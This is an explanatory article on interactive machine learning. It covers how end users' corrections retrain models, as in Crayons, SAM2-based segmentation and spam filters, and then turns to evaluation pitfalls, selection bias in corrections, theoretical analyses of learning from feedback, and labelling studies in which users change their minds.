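# Interactive machine learning: what happens when end users correct and retrain a model

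## How a user's correction changes a model

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by giving some input, seeing the changed model at once, and giving further input in response. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Specialists usually do the training, but in interactive machine learning an end user, someone who uses the system but did not build it, guides much of it. End users do this mainly through corrections, in which they mark a particular output as wrong and usually supply the right answer. Corrections are part of the training signal, the information that the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters, which also includes labels, ratings and rewards.

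The name comes from *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), in which Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, also introduced a program called Crayons. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) names both Crayons and a 2001 system by Ware and colleagues as early efforts. Crayons is the example later writers go back to, and it is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

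### One cycle of Crayons

Crayons trains pixel classifiers, programs that sort every pixel of an image into classes such as skin and background. Fails and Olsen built it for interface designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot and who knew no image processing. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, a companion paper from the same year, call the procedure a "paint, view, correct" loop. One pass goes like this:

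1. The designer loads some photographs of hands and defines two "crayons", Skin and Background.
2. She paints a few strokes with each over one photograph and leaves most of the pixels bare. Every painted pixel becomes a training example. The program describes it with about 175 numbers: the pixel's own colour values, and sums of those values over neighbouring patches up to 27 pixels wide.
3. From the painted pixels the program builds a decision tree, which is a branching series of threshold tests. At each branch the algorithm picks the test that best separates painted skin from painted background, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats.
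4. The tree labels all the pixels, painted or bare, and the program lays the result over the photograph as a translucent tint. Fails and Olsen wanted the training done in one to three seconds, because a designer who waits minutes for each result is no longer working interactively.
5. The designer looks for mistakes and paints over them, and the program builds a new tree.

In Fails and Olsen's example, the first tree labels too much of the hand as background. The designer paints the missed parts as skin. The next tree finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer paints a little of that area as background, and the result is about right.

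The designer added the skin paint to fix the hand, but it also changed labels elsewhere in the picture, because the program builds each tree from all the paint so far. This spillover is the method's main appeal, since it saves designers from painting every pixel. But it also means a correction can introduce errors where the user isn't looking, which is why Fails and Olsen have designers go back over all their training images as the classifier changes.

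Fails and Olsen's 2003 study timed ten people on four tasks with two learning algorithms. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews the results. People worked until their classifier agreed with a reference classifier on more than 97.5 per cent of pixels. They were split into two groups, which used the algorithms in opposite orders. On the skin task, the groups averaged 3:06 and 3:51 minutes with one algorithm, against 10:35 and 10:26 with the other. The algorithm that let people finish sooner took longer over each update, but it generalised better from the paint it had, which presumably left people with less to correct. The gap was smaller on simpler tasks, and in one group the other algorithm was slightly faster for finding paper cards. Fails and Olsen ran no significance tests, but the threefold difference on skin is unlikely to be due to chance.

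That result is slightly at odds with the companion paper, where Fails and Olsen write that the classifier's goal is "not to predict the designer's intent into new situations" but to reflect the painted examples quickly. Evidently both speed and generalisation mattered. The companion paper also reports a separate trial in which five users took, on average, between 39 seconds (for a laser spot) and 5 minutes 20 seconds (for skin) to reach 98 per cent agreement with hand-made labels. Users who painted only a little before checking the result often finished sooner than those who painted laboriously between checks. Four of the five said they had mainly watched which parts the classifier got right and wrong.

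The loop of correction and retraining shows users the model's errors, which prompts them to give useful input. Dudley and Kristensson point out that training on all of a user's strokes in one batch could produce the same final classifier. Without seeing the errors, though, the user would not have known which strokes to make.

### Rapid, focused and incremental updates

When developers run the training, users' corrections also change the model, but slowly. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists clustered protein structures for a group of biochemists. The specialists would produce a clustering and meet with the biochemists, who would object that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings, recompute the clusters and hold another meeting. Caruana and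 colleagues, who ran the project, became so frustrated that they wrote new algorithms that let people try out many clusterings in one sitting.

Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in interactive machine learning as more rapid, focused and incremental than those in a developer's cycle. The model changes immediately after the user's input (rapid), only a particular aspect of it changes (focused), and the change is small, so no single input transforms the model (incremental). In a developer's cycle, several things change together, and the new version can differ drastically from the old one. Somebody who makes one small change and sees one small result can steer the model by trial and error without knowing anything about learning algorithms.

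These properties are matters of degree. Crayons is rapid, but even this standard example is only roughly focused, because painting skin also disrupted how it classified the background.

Researchers agree less about how deliberate the input has to be. Knox, in course slides titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, counts only input that a person gives intentionally, as a teacher. Amershi and colleagues also include recommendations on Amazon and Netflix, where a user who likes or dislikes an item may just be expressing an opinion. Dudley and Kristensson include ReGroup, a tool for assembling groups of contacts on a social network, which treats every name the user skips as a negative example, although people skip names for all sorts of reasons. Users who do not realise they are teaching have no reason to be careful about it, and this matters more in consumer products than it did with Crayons.

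### Repairs, personal models and shared models

Suppose a user clicks on a mistake and the mistake disappears. The system may have done any of three things:

- It repaired the output on screen and left the model as it was.
- It changed a personal model, whose changes reach that user only.
- It changed a shared model, whose changes reach everybody.

A model update is a change to a personal or shared model. A repair corrects one output but leaves the model unchanged, so the same mistake can come back on the next example.

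Crayons worked on image segmentation, the task of outlining objects. SAM2 is a leading current model for doing this in video. When a user clicks on an error, SAM2 redraws the outline and stores the correction in a memory bank as context for later frames, but its parameters don't change. In *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a video of playing cards separating in which the user had to make 14 corrections over more than five minutes, largely for the same kind of error.

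Live Interactive Training attaches a small trainable module of 35,000 parameters to the frozen model and trains it for about half a second after each correction. With the module, the card video took 5 corrections. The system resets the module when the next video begins, so this personal model lasts for only one video.

Yang and colleagues tested the system mainly with synthetic corrections. A script compared each frame with the true outline and measured the overlap (the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one). Whenever the overlap fell below 0.5, the script clicked on the centre of the error up to three times, and if that failed it supplied the true outline. On difficult videos the number of corrections fell by 18 to 34 per cent, depending on the dataset. The script never overlooks a bad frame or clicks in the wrong place, so these figures show how the system learns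 from nearly perfect corrections. Six volunteers also tried the system on a few videos each. They made 42 per cent fewer corrections with it than without it and spent 23 per cent less time correcting. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small and had looked through the true outlines beforehand.

Yang and colleagues also tried training part of SAM2 itself on each correction, with no separate module. On one dataset, this increased the user's work from an average of 27.4 corrections per video with no learning to 32.5. They suspect that the model overfitted to the errors.

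Xu, Addison and colleagues (2026), in *BrainIAC*, object that a model with frozen parameters repeats its errors from scan to scan. Their system, also called BrainIAC, outlines lesions in brain scans. It updates its parameters from a clinician's clicks and keeps the changes for later images. After each click, it draws a new outline and uses it as the correct answer for the old one in training. Once the clinician is satisfied, the final outline becomes the target for further training. Any error the clinician misses therefore enters the training data as correct.

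Whether BrainIAC changes a personal model or a shared one would depend on where it is installed. The same clicks and code would change a personal model on one radiologist's workstation and a shared model on a server for a whole department.

The user cannot tell from the screen which of the three has happened, because in each case she clicks and the outline moves. She could watch whether the same mistake returns on the next scan, or ask a colleague whether his copy has changed too, but even then an easier scan could make the model seem better. Sporring similarly warns researchers to record what a system updates, since an interactive interface does not reveal it. Knowing whether the parameters changed is also not enough to tell whether a correction will affect later images. BIFSeg changes its parameters, but only to suit the current image. MultiverSeg leaves its parameters unchanged within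 a session, but keeps finished images as context to help with later ones.

It is also hard to tell whether a correction has changed the model behind a chatbot. The chatbot may get the point right for the rest of the conversation only because the correction is in its input. Nobody can tell from the reply whether the company will later train on that conversation, or who would benefit if it did.

### How to score a model that keeps changing

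A user can't judge a model well by watching errors disappear, because she is mostly looking at examples she has just corrected. Developers avoid this problem by dividing their labelled examples into three sets. They adjust the parameters on the training set and, while they are still changing the model, compare versions on the development set. They measure real performance on the held-out test set, which plays no part in training or in choosing between versions. It is easy to let the test set influence these decisions by mistake. XpertLoop, a 2026 system that retrains on experts' corrections of medical scans, stopped retraining when its test-set score levelled off, and Sporring objects that this set therefore no longer provides an untouched evaluation.

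Suppose a spam filter sorts 100 messages, 20 of which are spam. It flags 16 messages, and 12 of those are spam. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, here 12/16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of spam that the filter flags, here 12/20, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy can be high even when a filter catches no spam, since a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 80 of these 100 messages correctly.

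Suppose the filter has this score on two sets of 100 messages, a development set that the user can see and a hidden test set. She notices that four of the missed spam messages in the development set mention an invoice, and she teaches the filter to flag the word "invoice". In the test set, the word occurs in four genuine bills and in none of the missed spam.

| | Flagged | Of those, spam | Precision | Recall | F1 |
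|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets, before | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Development set, after | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test set, after | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score she sees has risen from 0.67 to 0.80, but the filter has got worse. This is overfitting, which happens when changes improve results on the examples used to make or choose them but not on new ones. This example is made up, but Wu, Weld and Heer found overfitting when people edited a real classifier, as they report in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*.

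By this standard, the Crayons timings provide little evidence about performance on new photographs. The five-user trial measured agreement with hand-made labels on the training images, and the ten-user study measured agreement with another classifier.

Interaction adds a complication because the user picks the examples. Olsen, in a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, remarks that a user in a tight feedback loop changes the distribution of the training data. People paint where the errors are, so the corrected pixels are a biased sample of the image, and the model's score on them doesn't estimate its score on the remaining pixels.

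In active learning, an algorithm selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, often those the model is least certain about. Crayons did not use active learning and gave users no guidance on which pixels to paint or when to stop, so a later Brigham Young thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, tested seven active-learning techniques on it.

The user may change as well as the model. Amershi and colleagues describe students who trained gesture-controlled musical instruments with a system called Wekinator, some of whom adjusted their goals to match what the system could do. Such a student could be content with a model that had hardly improved, while another user could give up on a model that was getting better in ways she never saw. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether users' corrections improve the model on new examples and whether users can tell if they did.

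## What a set of corrections can tell a learner, in theory

Whether corrections improve a model is partly a mathematical question. Researchers assume something about how a user makes corrections, then derive what a learner (the training program and its model) could gain from them. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumption. People correct the errors they notice and care about, so the most convenient assumption, that corrections are a random sample of the model's errors, is nearly always false.

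### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 emails and makes 40 errors, letting 20 spam messages into the inbox and sending 20 good emails to the spam folder. The user sees the spam whenever she opens her inbox, and she corrects 18 of those errors. She seldom looks in the spam folder, so she corrects only 2 of the errors there. As a result, 90 per cent of her 20 corrections mark an email as spam, although the filter made both kinds of error equally often.

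If the learner treats these corrections as representative of all the filter's mistakes, it will make the filter stricter. The filter will then send more good email to the spam folder, where she seldom looks, and her inbox will seem better than before.

The standard remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each correction as one divided by the chance that the user would make it:

| | Errors | Chance that she fixes one | Corrections | Weight of each | Weighted total |
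|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed spam | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 20 |
| Good email binned | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 20 |

If a user has a one-in-ten chance of fixing an error, that error appears among the corrections a tenth of the time. Weighting it by ten when it appears makes it count once on average. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the proof for recommender systems, where users choose what to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses such weights to train and evaluate recommenders.

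The weighted total is right only on average, and any single total can be far off. If each of the 20 binned emails has an independent one-in-ten chance of rescue, the user has a 12 per cent chance of rescuing none, which gives a total of zero, and a 9 per cent chance of rescuing four, which gives a total of 40. The total also depends on getting the chance of rescue right. A designer who guesses 0.3 where the truth is 0.1 will estimate fewer than 7 errors from 2 rescues, instead of 20. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes both problems, high variance and dependence on accurate chances, and describes setting the chances as still a major challenge.

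The difficulty is that a log of corrections doesn't contain the chances. Sporring puts the problem in one line, which for email reads:

share of emails she corrects = share that are wrong × chance that she corrects a wrong one

Here she corrects 2 per cent of the emails. That fits the true story, in which 4 per cent are wrong and she fixes half of them. It fits equally well if 2 per cent are wrong and she fixes them all, or if 20 per cent are wrong and she fixes a tenth. An email she left alone may be in the right place, or she may have overlooked it, been unsure about it or put it off. In Sporring's phrase, "non-correction is not acceptance". (The equation assumes that she never "corrects" an email that was already right. Allowing for that adds another unknown.)

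Weighting fails when the chance of a correction is zero, because there are no corrections to weight. According to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), users who never check the mail marked as spam give feedback that can severely impair learners that update only on mistakes. The learner has to get some labels another way. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh mention delivering a few suspected spam messages to the inbox so that the user will report them.

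Another way to get labels is to ask users for them instead of waiting for complaints. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) describes how Hotmail polled more than 100,000 volunteers a day for labels on their messages. Volunteers may differ from other users. They also disagreed with one another about newsletters and advertisements, so even a perfectly representative sample would not have given a single right answer for every message.

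A small unbiased sample can also help to estimate the chances. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that do this for recommenders, and notes that such ratings are costly and therefore few. Sporring proposes a similar audit for images, where someone independently checks a random selection of the regions the user left unmarked. If the email user's spam folder holds 400 messages, checking 100 at random would turn up four or five of the 18 good ones still in it, which is enough to show that her corrections are badly lopsided.

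Chatbot ratings have the same problem, since the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly very pleased or very displeased. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated this and found that the plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to 4–13 points, but only when it started from outside knowledge of how often satisfied users click and how heavily complaints outweigh praise. Versions with weak starting assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points, little better than the plain average.

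The probability that an example gets chosen is easier to know when an algorithm does the choosing, as in the active learning that Yinglun Zhu's 2023 dissertation, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, studies. A program that picks examples at random can log the probability of each pick, but it can't log whether a person read an email and decided to leave it alone.

### Information, improvement and effort

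Even a fair sample of corrections may not produce a better model. Sporring's October 2026 review separates three things that people tend to conflate when they call a correction useful: the information it contains, how much it improves the learner, and how much it improves the learner per unit of human effort.

Information is a reduction in uncertainty about the target, meaning the labelling the user has in mind. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits. Narrowing two equally likely targets down to one provides one bit of information.

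information gain = H(target) before the correction − H(target) after it

A model improves when its error falls on the examples chosen to judge it. Sporring measures error as distortion. When every example has one right label, distortion is the average of −log₂(probability that the model gives to the right label). The value for a single example is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 1/2, and 3 bits if it is 1/8.

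improvement = distortion before − distortion after

For effort, Sporring sets a budget b and looks for the way of interacting that does best within it:

minimise expected distortion, subject to expected human cost ≤ b

The cost can be in marks or in seconds, but one has to say which.

A toy example in the review shows how the information in a set of corrections can differ from the improvement it produces. Four pixels have the true labels background, background, background and foreground. The model gives the right label a probability of 1 on pixel 1 (which the user has already marked), 1/8 on pixel 2, and 1/2 on pixels 3 and 4. Its distortion is (0 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25 bits. The user may mark two pixels, and each mark fixes the model on that pixel only.

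| Pixels marked | Information gain | Distortion after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.75 bits |

Marking pixels 3 and 4 reveals two unknown labels. Marking pixels 1 and 2 reveals only one, because the user had already given the label for pixel 1, but it improves the model more because the model was confidently wrong about pixel 2. The information column measures what an ideal observer learns, and that observer, unlike the model, starts out undecided about pixel 2. A user who marked only pixel 2 would get the whole 0.75 bits from one mark, three times as much per mark as a user who marked pixels 3 and 4.

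Sporring also derives how the two quantities relate on average:

average improvement = information about the labels to predict + shortfall before − shortfall after

The shortfall is how much worse the actual learner predicts than an ideal learner with the same records. An ideal learner has no shortfall, so its average improvement equals the information it receives. A real learner can fail to benefit from a good correction because it fits the correction badly or makes its predictions worse elsewhere, as Crayons did with the background when the designer painted skin. The equation holds only for this logarithmic measure of error and only on average over possible targets and corrections, so a particular correction may not help.

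Two studies in the review show the gaps in practice. In a test of BIFSeg, two methods started from the same outlines of brain tumours and received the same scribbled corrections from two clinicians. On the tumour core, one method scored 87.49 per cent for overlap with the reference and the other 85.93. The difference came from how they used the corrections. In a microscopy study, five people outlined organoids with each of two tools, at 0.7 seconds per object. The tool that gave the better finished outlines (0.76 against 0.72 on an accuracy scale) scored worse on test images afterwards (0.42 against 0.51), so judging by the corrected images would have led to the wrong choice of tool for later work.

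Effort is just as easy to mismeasure, because counting clicks leaves out the time spent looking for errors. Benenson and colleagues, whose timings Sporring reviews, found that annotators took about four seconds to look at an outline and decide that it needed no clicks. Rounds with four clicks were quicker than rounds with three, and later rounds took longer than early ones, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. When RootPainter's developers tested the program, correcting a model gave slightly better results on held-out measurements than labelling images in full for the same length of time (an R² of 0.80 against 0.75), but the difference was not statistically significant. The only annotators were two of the developers, who always did the correcting first.

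### Learning from the choice of example

The user's choice of what to correct can carry information, although weighting treats it as a nuisance. Sporring gives an extreme case with the same four pixels. Suppose the target is either all background or all background except pixel 4, and the screen shows only pixels 1 and 2. Those two pixels are background either way, so their labels can't distinguish the two targets. Now suppose the user and the learner share a convention that she marks pixel 1 if everything is background and pixel 2 otherwise. The learner can then infer the whole target from which pixel she marks. If she doesn't know the convention, a learner that relies on it will become certain of an answer it has no evidence for.

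Real teachers tend to pick helpful examples. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the target chooses examples that will bring a learner to it quickly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, let the teacher choose each example to suit the learner's current state, and proved that this can reduce the number of examples needed. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, extended this with a learner that takes into account that a teacher is choosing its examples.

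In each round of their procedure, the teacher gets a random batch of 20 labelled examples and picks the one that should move the learner's parameters closest to the target. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to fit that example and moves on. The teacher-aware learner makes a second adjustment, based on how the chosen example differs from the alternatives in the batch. If g is the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises the error on an example fastest, the two adjustments are:

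- fitting the example: −η × g(chosen)
- learning from the choice: −2βη² × (g(chosen) − average g over the batch)

Here η is the step size, and β is the learner's assumption about how reliably the teacher picks the best example. The average gives more weight to examples that such a teacher would be more likely to pick. When β is zero, the second adjustment vanishes and the learner is back to assuming that examples arrive at random.

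Yuan and colleagues proved that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as the ordinary one, under certain conditions. The measure of error must be convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the lowest point overall), the teacher must follow the assumed rule, the chosen example must really be more useful than the runner-up, and β must be large enough.

Human teachers follow no such rule, so the researchers also ran a trial with people. Participants taught a program which squares of a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. In each round they saw ten arrows, each showing a move from one square, and chose the most helpful one. Every participant taught both kinds of learner, and the teacher-aware one got significantly closer to the true map. As expected, it did less well than it had with a programmed teacher.

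The advantage disappeared when a teacher chose the examples at random. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to over-interpretation, since the learner was finding meaning in choices that had none. A wrong model of the teacher can therefore remove the whole benefit. They also tried a hostile teacher that always chose the least helpful example. A learner with the right model of this teacher still learned effectively, while an ordinary learner barely improved.

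A further obstacle to using this on corrections is that the learner needs labels for the examples the teacher passed over. Yuan and colleagues call this a mild requirement, but Sporring points out that people who correct images usually leave the alternatives unlabelled. The same goes for the email user, who passed over every email she didn't touch. The learner can't tell which of those she read.

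### Corrections that are better but not right

So far each correction has come with the right answer. Often a user only makes the output somewhat better, for instance by fixing the worst sentence in a draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out what a learner can get from such feedback. Let U be how useful a result is to the user. Their condition is:

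U(corrected) − U(shown) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(shown)) − ξ

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user's correction achieves. The slack ξ covers the occasions when she achieves less, or makes things worse. The learner scores possible results with a weighted sum of their features and shows the one with the highest score. After a correction, it adds the features of the corrected result to its weights and subtracts those of the result it had shown. Over T rounds, the average loss of usefulness compared with always showing the best result is at most:

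(average slack)/α + 2R‖w‖/(α√T)

R is a limit on the size of the features, and ‖w‖ is the size of the user's true weights. Four times as many corrections halve the right-hand term. The term is ten times larger for a user who closes only a tenth of the gap each time than for one who always supplies the best result, but it still approaches zero, even if nobody ever tells the learner the right answer. The left-hand term doesn't shrink with more rounds, so the guarantee stays loose if users keep making corrections that fall short of the assumed α.

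Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the condition against records of 16 students who had used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new list with the original, using relevance rankings from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent, with no difference for the rest. Clicks were still informative when students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. The study is small and covers only one task, but it does test the assumption on people. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014), Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli extended the theory to experts who can make only small local improvements, and aimed to minimise the experts' total effort.

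*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who edit a language model's drafts. A learner can treat the edited text as an answer to imitate, as evidence that the user prefers it to the draft, or as a penalty that grows with the amount the user changed. If the user only half-fixed the draft, imitation teaches the model to write half-fixed drafts, but it is still true that the user prefers the edited version. Misra and colleagues proved that each approach does better in some circumstances, so they trained several models and used an algorithm that shifted towards whichever one needed the least editing in use. In tests with simulated users, this did better than relying on any one kind of feedback.

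Their proofs assume that users are more likely to change text A into text B than B into A, by the same factor that an ideal model is more likely to write B than A. They also assume that a user starting from any draft has some chance of arriving at the best possible text. Both assumptions seem optimistic for somebody answering email in a hurry. As with the unopened spam folder, a lack of corrections can also be misleading, because a draft left unchanged has a cost of zero and a user who sends it unread looks perfectly satisfied.

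### Users who repeat the data back

A system that shows users what it has learned before asking their opinion can end up counting its training data twice. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from the words in product reviews, and its training data suggest an 80 per cent chance that a certain word matters. A user with no opinion of her own sees the figure and answers "80 per cent". If the system treats her answer as independent evidence, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, even though she added no information. If the original pattern was a fluke, her answer contributes to overfitting.

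Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this "double use of data". A development set no longer protects against overfitting once the user changes the model in response to results on that set, as in the earlier "invoice" example.

Their remedy is to model the user. They assume that she combines what the system showed her with what she already knew, following Bayes' theorem, and they divide out the part that came from the system:

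evidence from the user = odds in her answer ÷ odds the system showed her

For the user who repeats 80 per cent, this gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which is no evidence. If she had answered 90 per cent, or 9 to 1, her evidence would be 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. For a single word considered alone, the updated model would then give 90 per cent, the same as her answer. Her answer already took the training data into account, so without the division the model would count that data twice and give 97 per cent.

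Daee and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, with 500 reviews for training and 4,649 for testing. They recruited 48 university students and researchers, and excluded three who had skipped most of the questions or rushed. Each participant moved sliders to judge how relevant 70 keywords were to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimate for the other 22.

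| | Average squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimate, answers taken at face value | 1.744 |
| The same answers, after the correction for double use | 1.705 |

The participants clearly knew something useful. Correcting for double use increased the benefit of their answers by about 40% (from 0.091 to 0.130) and reduced the error for all 22 of them. The correction reused the same answers, so differences between people can't explain the gain.

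It is less clear that the method works for the reason given. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't paid much attention to the model's estimates. For anyone who ignored them, the correction would remove an influence that was never there, which would probably do harm. These participants may have been influenced without noticing, and Daee and colleagues mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value. The correction may also have removed too much. Participants' answers correlated with the model's estimates at 0.46 when they could see the estimates. The correlation was still 0.33 when they couldn't, presumably because some words really do predict ratings. After the correction, the 0.46 fell to −0.017. Daee and colleagues take this as success, but an ideal correction would have kept the agreement that was there even when participants couldn't see the estimates.

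### Assumed users and real ones

Theory can't show how real users behave, because a proof only derives what follows from assumptions about them. Checking those assumptions requires observing people. Daee and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to expect users to be completely rational. Sporring's equations keep the target fixed throughout a session, though people may revise their idea of a category as they label. Many analyses assume that corrections are accurate, but Cormack and Mojdeh put the usual error rate in email users' labels at 5 per cent or more.

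Such details can change results a good deal. Sporring reviews RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 real clicks on images and used them to build a simulated user. Segmentation programs needed roughly 5 to 29 per cent more clicks from this simulated user than from a conventional one to reach the same quality.

Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, compared 18 people with a simulated teacher who is never wrong. The participants had four seconds per screen to label pictures of cats and dogs, while a program learned from their labels and began to fill in its own guesses. With one or three pictures on the screen, the program learned about as well from people as from the simulated teacher. The gap widened with six pictures and again with nine. Showing people only the pictures that the program was unsure about helped when the screen was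 crowded. When the program showed every picture, it treated any guess that a participant left unchanged as a confirmed label and trained on it, although with nine pictures and four seconds, people often hadn't had time to look.

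## Labelling studies in which users change their minds

Most learning programs treat each label as evidence about one fixed target. This works if users know what they want before they begin, but often they don't. Someone labelling web pages as "cat" or "not cat" may never have thought about cat posters until she comes across a page that sells them. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as she labels examples.

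Concept evolution is easy to confuse with concept drift, which is a change in the data. The University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5* gives the example of a news recommender, where a reader's idea of interesting news may stay the same while the news keeps changing. Programs often handle drift by discarding old data or giving it less weight. That would be wasteful for the cat pages, because the user still agrees with most of her early labels and only needs to change the ones for posters.

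### The same 200 pages, four weeks apart

Kulesza and colleagues asked nine machine-learning experts to label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, to find out how common concept evolution is. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reported that the experts gave 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A typical expert therefore changed about 37 labels. The experts knew how inconsistent labels affect a model, so ordinary users are probably no more consistent.

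Random slips alone could produce that level of agreement. If an expert gives the wrong one of two labels with probability e, independently in each session, her labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e at 0.10, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. About 20 careless labels out of 200 in each session would be enough.

But carelessness doesn't explain the direction of the changes. A chi-square test of symmetry, which compares how many labels changed in each direction, gave a significant result for six of the nine experts. Someone who slips at random, at the same rate both times, should change about as many pages from yes to no as from no to yes. With 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 would be uneven enough to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. By chance, fewer than one person in nine should show such a split, so most of the experts had probably become stricter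 or more lenient. The other three may have changed their minds too, since the test misses anyone who starts accepting some pages and rejecting a similar number of others.

A shift like this harms a model differently from random error. In a made-up example, a user labels 200 pages, including 40 cat posters, and ends up deciding that posters don't count as cats. In one case, she held this view all along but mislabelled a random tenth of the pages. In the other, she made no slips but counted posters as cats for the first half of the session.

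| | Posters labelled "cat" | Posters labelled "not cat" | Other pages mislabelled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Change of mind halfway | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Both sets are 10 per cent wrong by her final standard. A program can still learn from the first set that posters aren't cats, because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by nine to one. The second set gives it no basis for classifying posters. She could label more posters until the new labels outnumbered the old ones, but finding and changing the 20 old labels would be much quicker. An ordinary labelling tool makes that difficult, because it shows her only a running count for each category.

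### Grouping examples before settling their labels

Kulesza and colleagues designed structured labelling to make such changes easy. It works like this:

1. A page appears with a question, such as "Is this a cat?" The user can answer "yes", "no" or "could be", so she doesn't have to settle a hard case straight away.
2. She drags the page into a group within one of those categories. An obvious case might go into "Definitely cat".
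3. If no group fits, she creates one, such as "Cat posters" or "Lions", and gives it a name that will remind her later what she decided.
4. When she changes her mind, she can move, merge or split groups. Moving "Cat posters" from "yes" to "no" relabels every page in the group.

The assisted version adds a summary of each group's contents and marks a recommended group for the current page with a yellow star. It also shows similar unlabelled pages to help the user judge whether a new group is worth creating. A related patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes ways to choose the recommended group, such as comparing the words on a page with those on the pages already in each group.

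The controlled study compared ordinary labelling with the two structured versions. According to Amershi, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more, labelled more consistently and preferred the tool. The p-values for revisions, consistency and number of groups were all below 0.038, and the lowest was below 0.001. She doesn't mention speed in her summary, although creating and naming groups is extra work.

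People seem to have revised more because they had always wanted to and now had a practical way to do so. If they had only been dithering, their labels should not have become more consistent. But consistent labels can still be inaccurate. A user of the assisted version who accepted every starred group would label similar pages alike even if she had stopped thinking about them. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, which deals with analysts whose categories take shape as they read, also criticises structured labelling for its limited transparency.

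Amershi points out that the groups can also be used after labelling to measure a model's accuracy on each one. In the cat example, a model could have a respectable overall score and still get half the posters wrong.

Changes of mind cause more trouble when the user never knew she had given a label. This can happen in ReGroup, the contact-grouping tool that learns from skipped names. A user inviting "friends from work" might skip a former colleague, then decide ten names later to invite former colleagues too. She can easily add him, but she may not realise that the program has been learning from her decision to exclude him and people like him, and she has no list of those decisions to revise.

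### Leaving the boundary open

Several people labelling together face a similar problem, because each may define the concept differently. The usual remedies are to write detailed guidelines or to screen out workers whose labels look poor. But guideline writers have to anticipate cases that nobody has seen yet, and screening can exclude honest workers who read an ambiguous instruction differently. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes a system of the same name that instead treats disagreement between crowdworkers as a sign that the concept is ambiguous. The system sorts the disputed items into groups of related examples, and the person who commissioned the labels can look at each group before deciding how to label it.

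Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines but cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing. Chang and colleagues argue that the owner recovers some of that cost later by reusing the same groups to draw several label boundaries without new data. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't.

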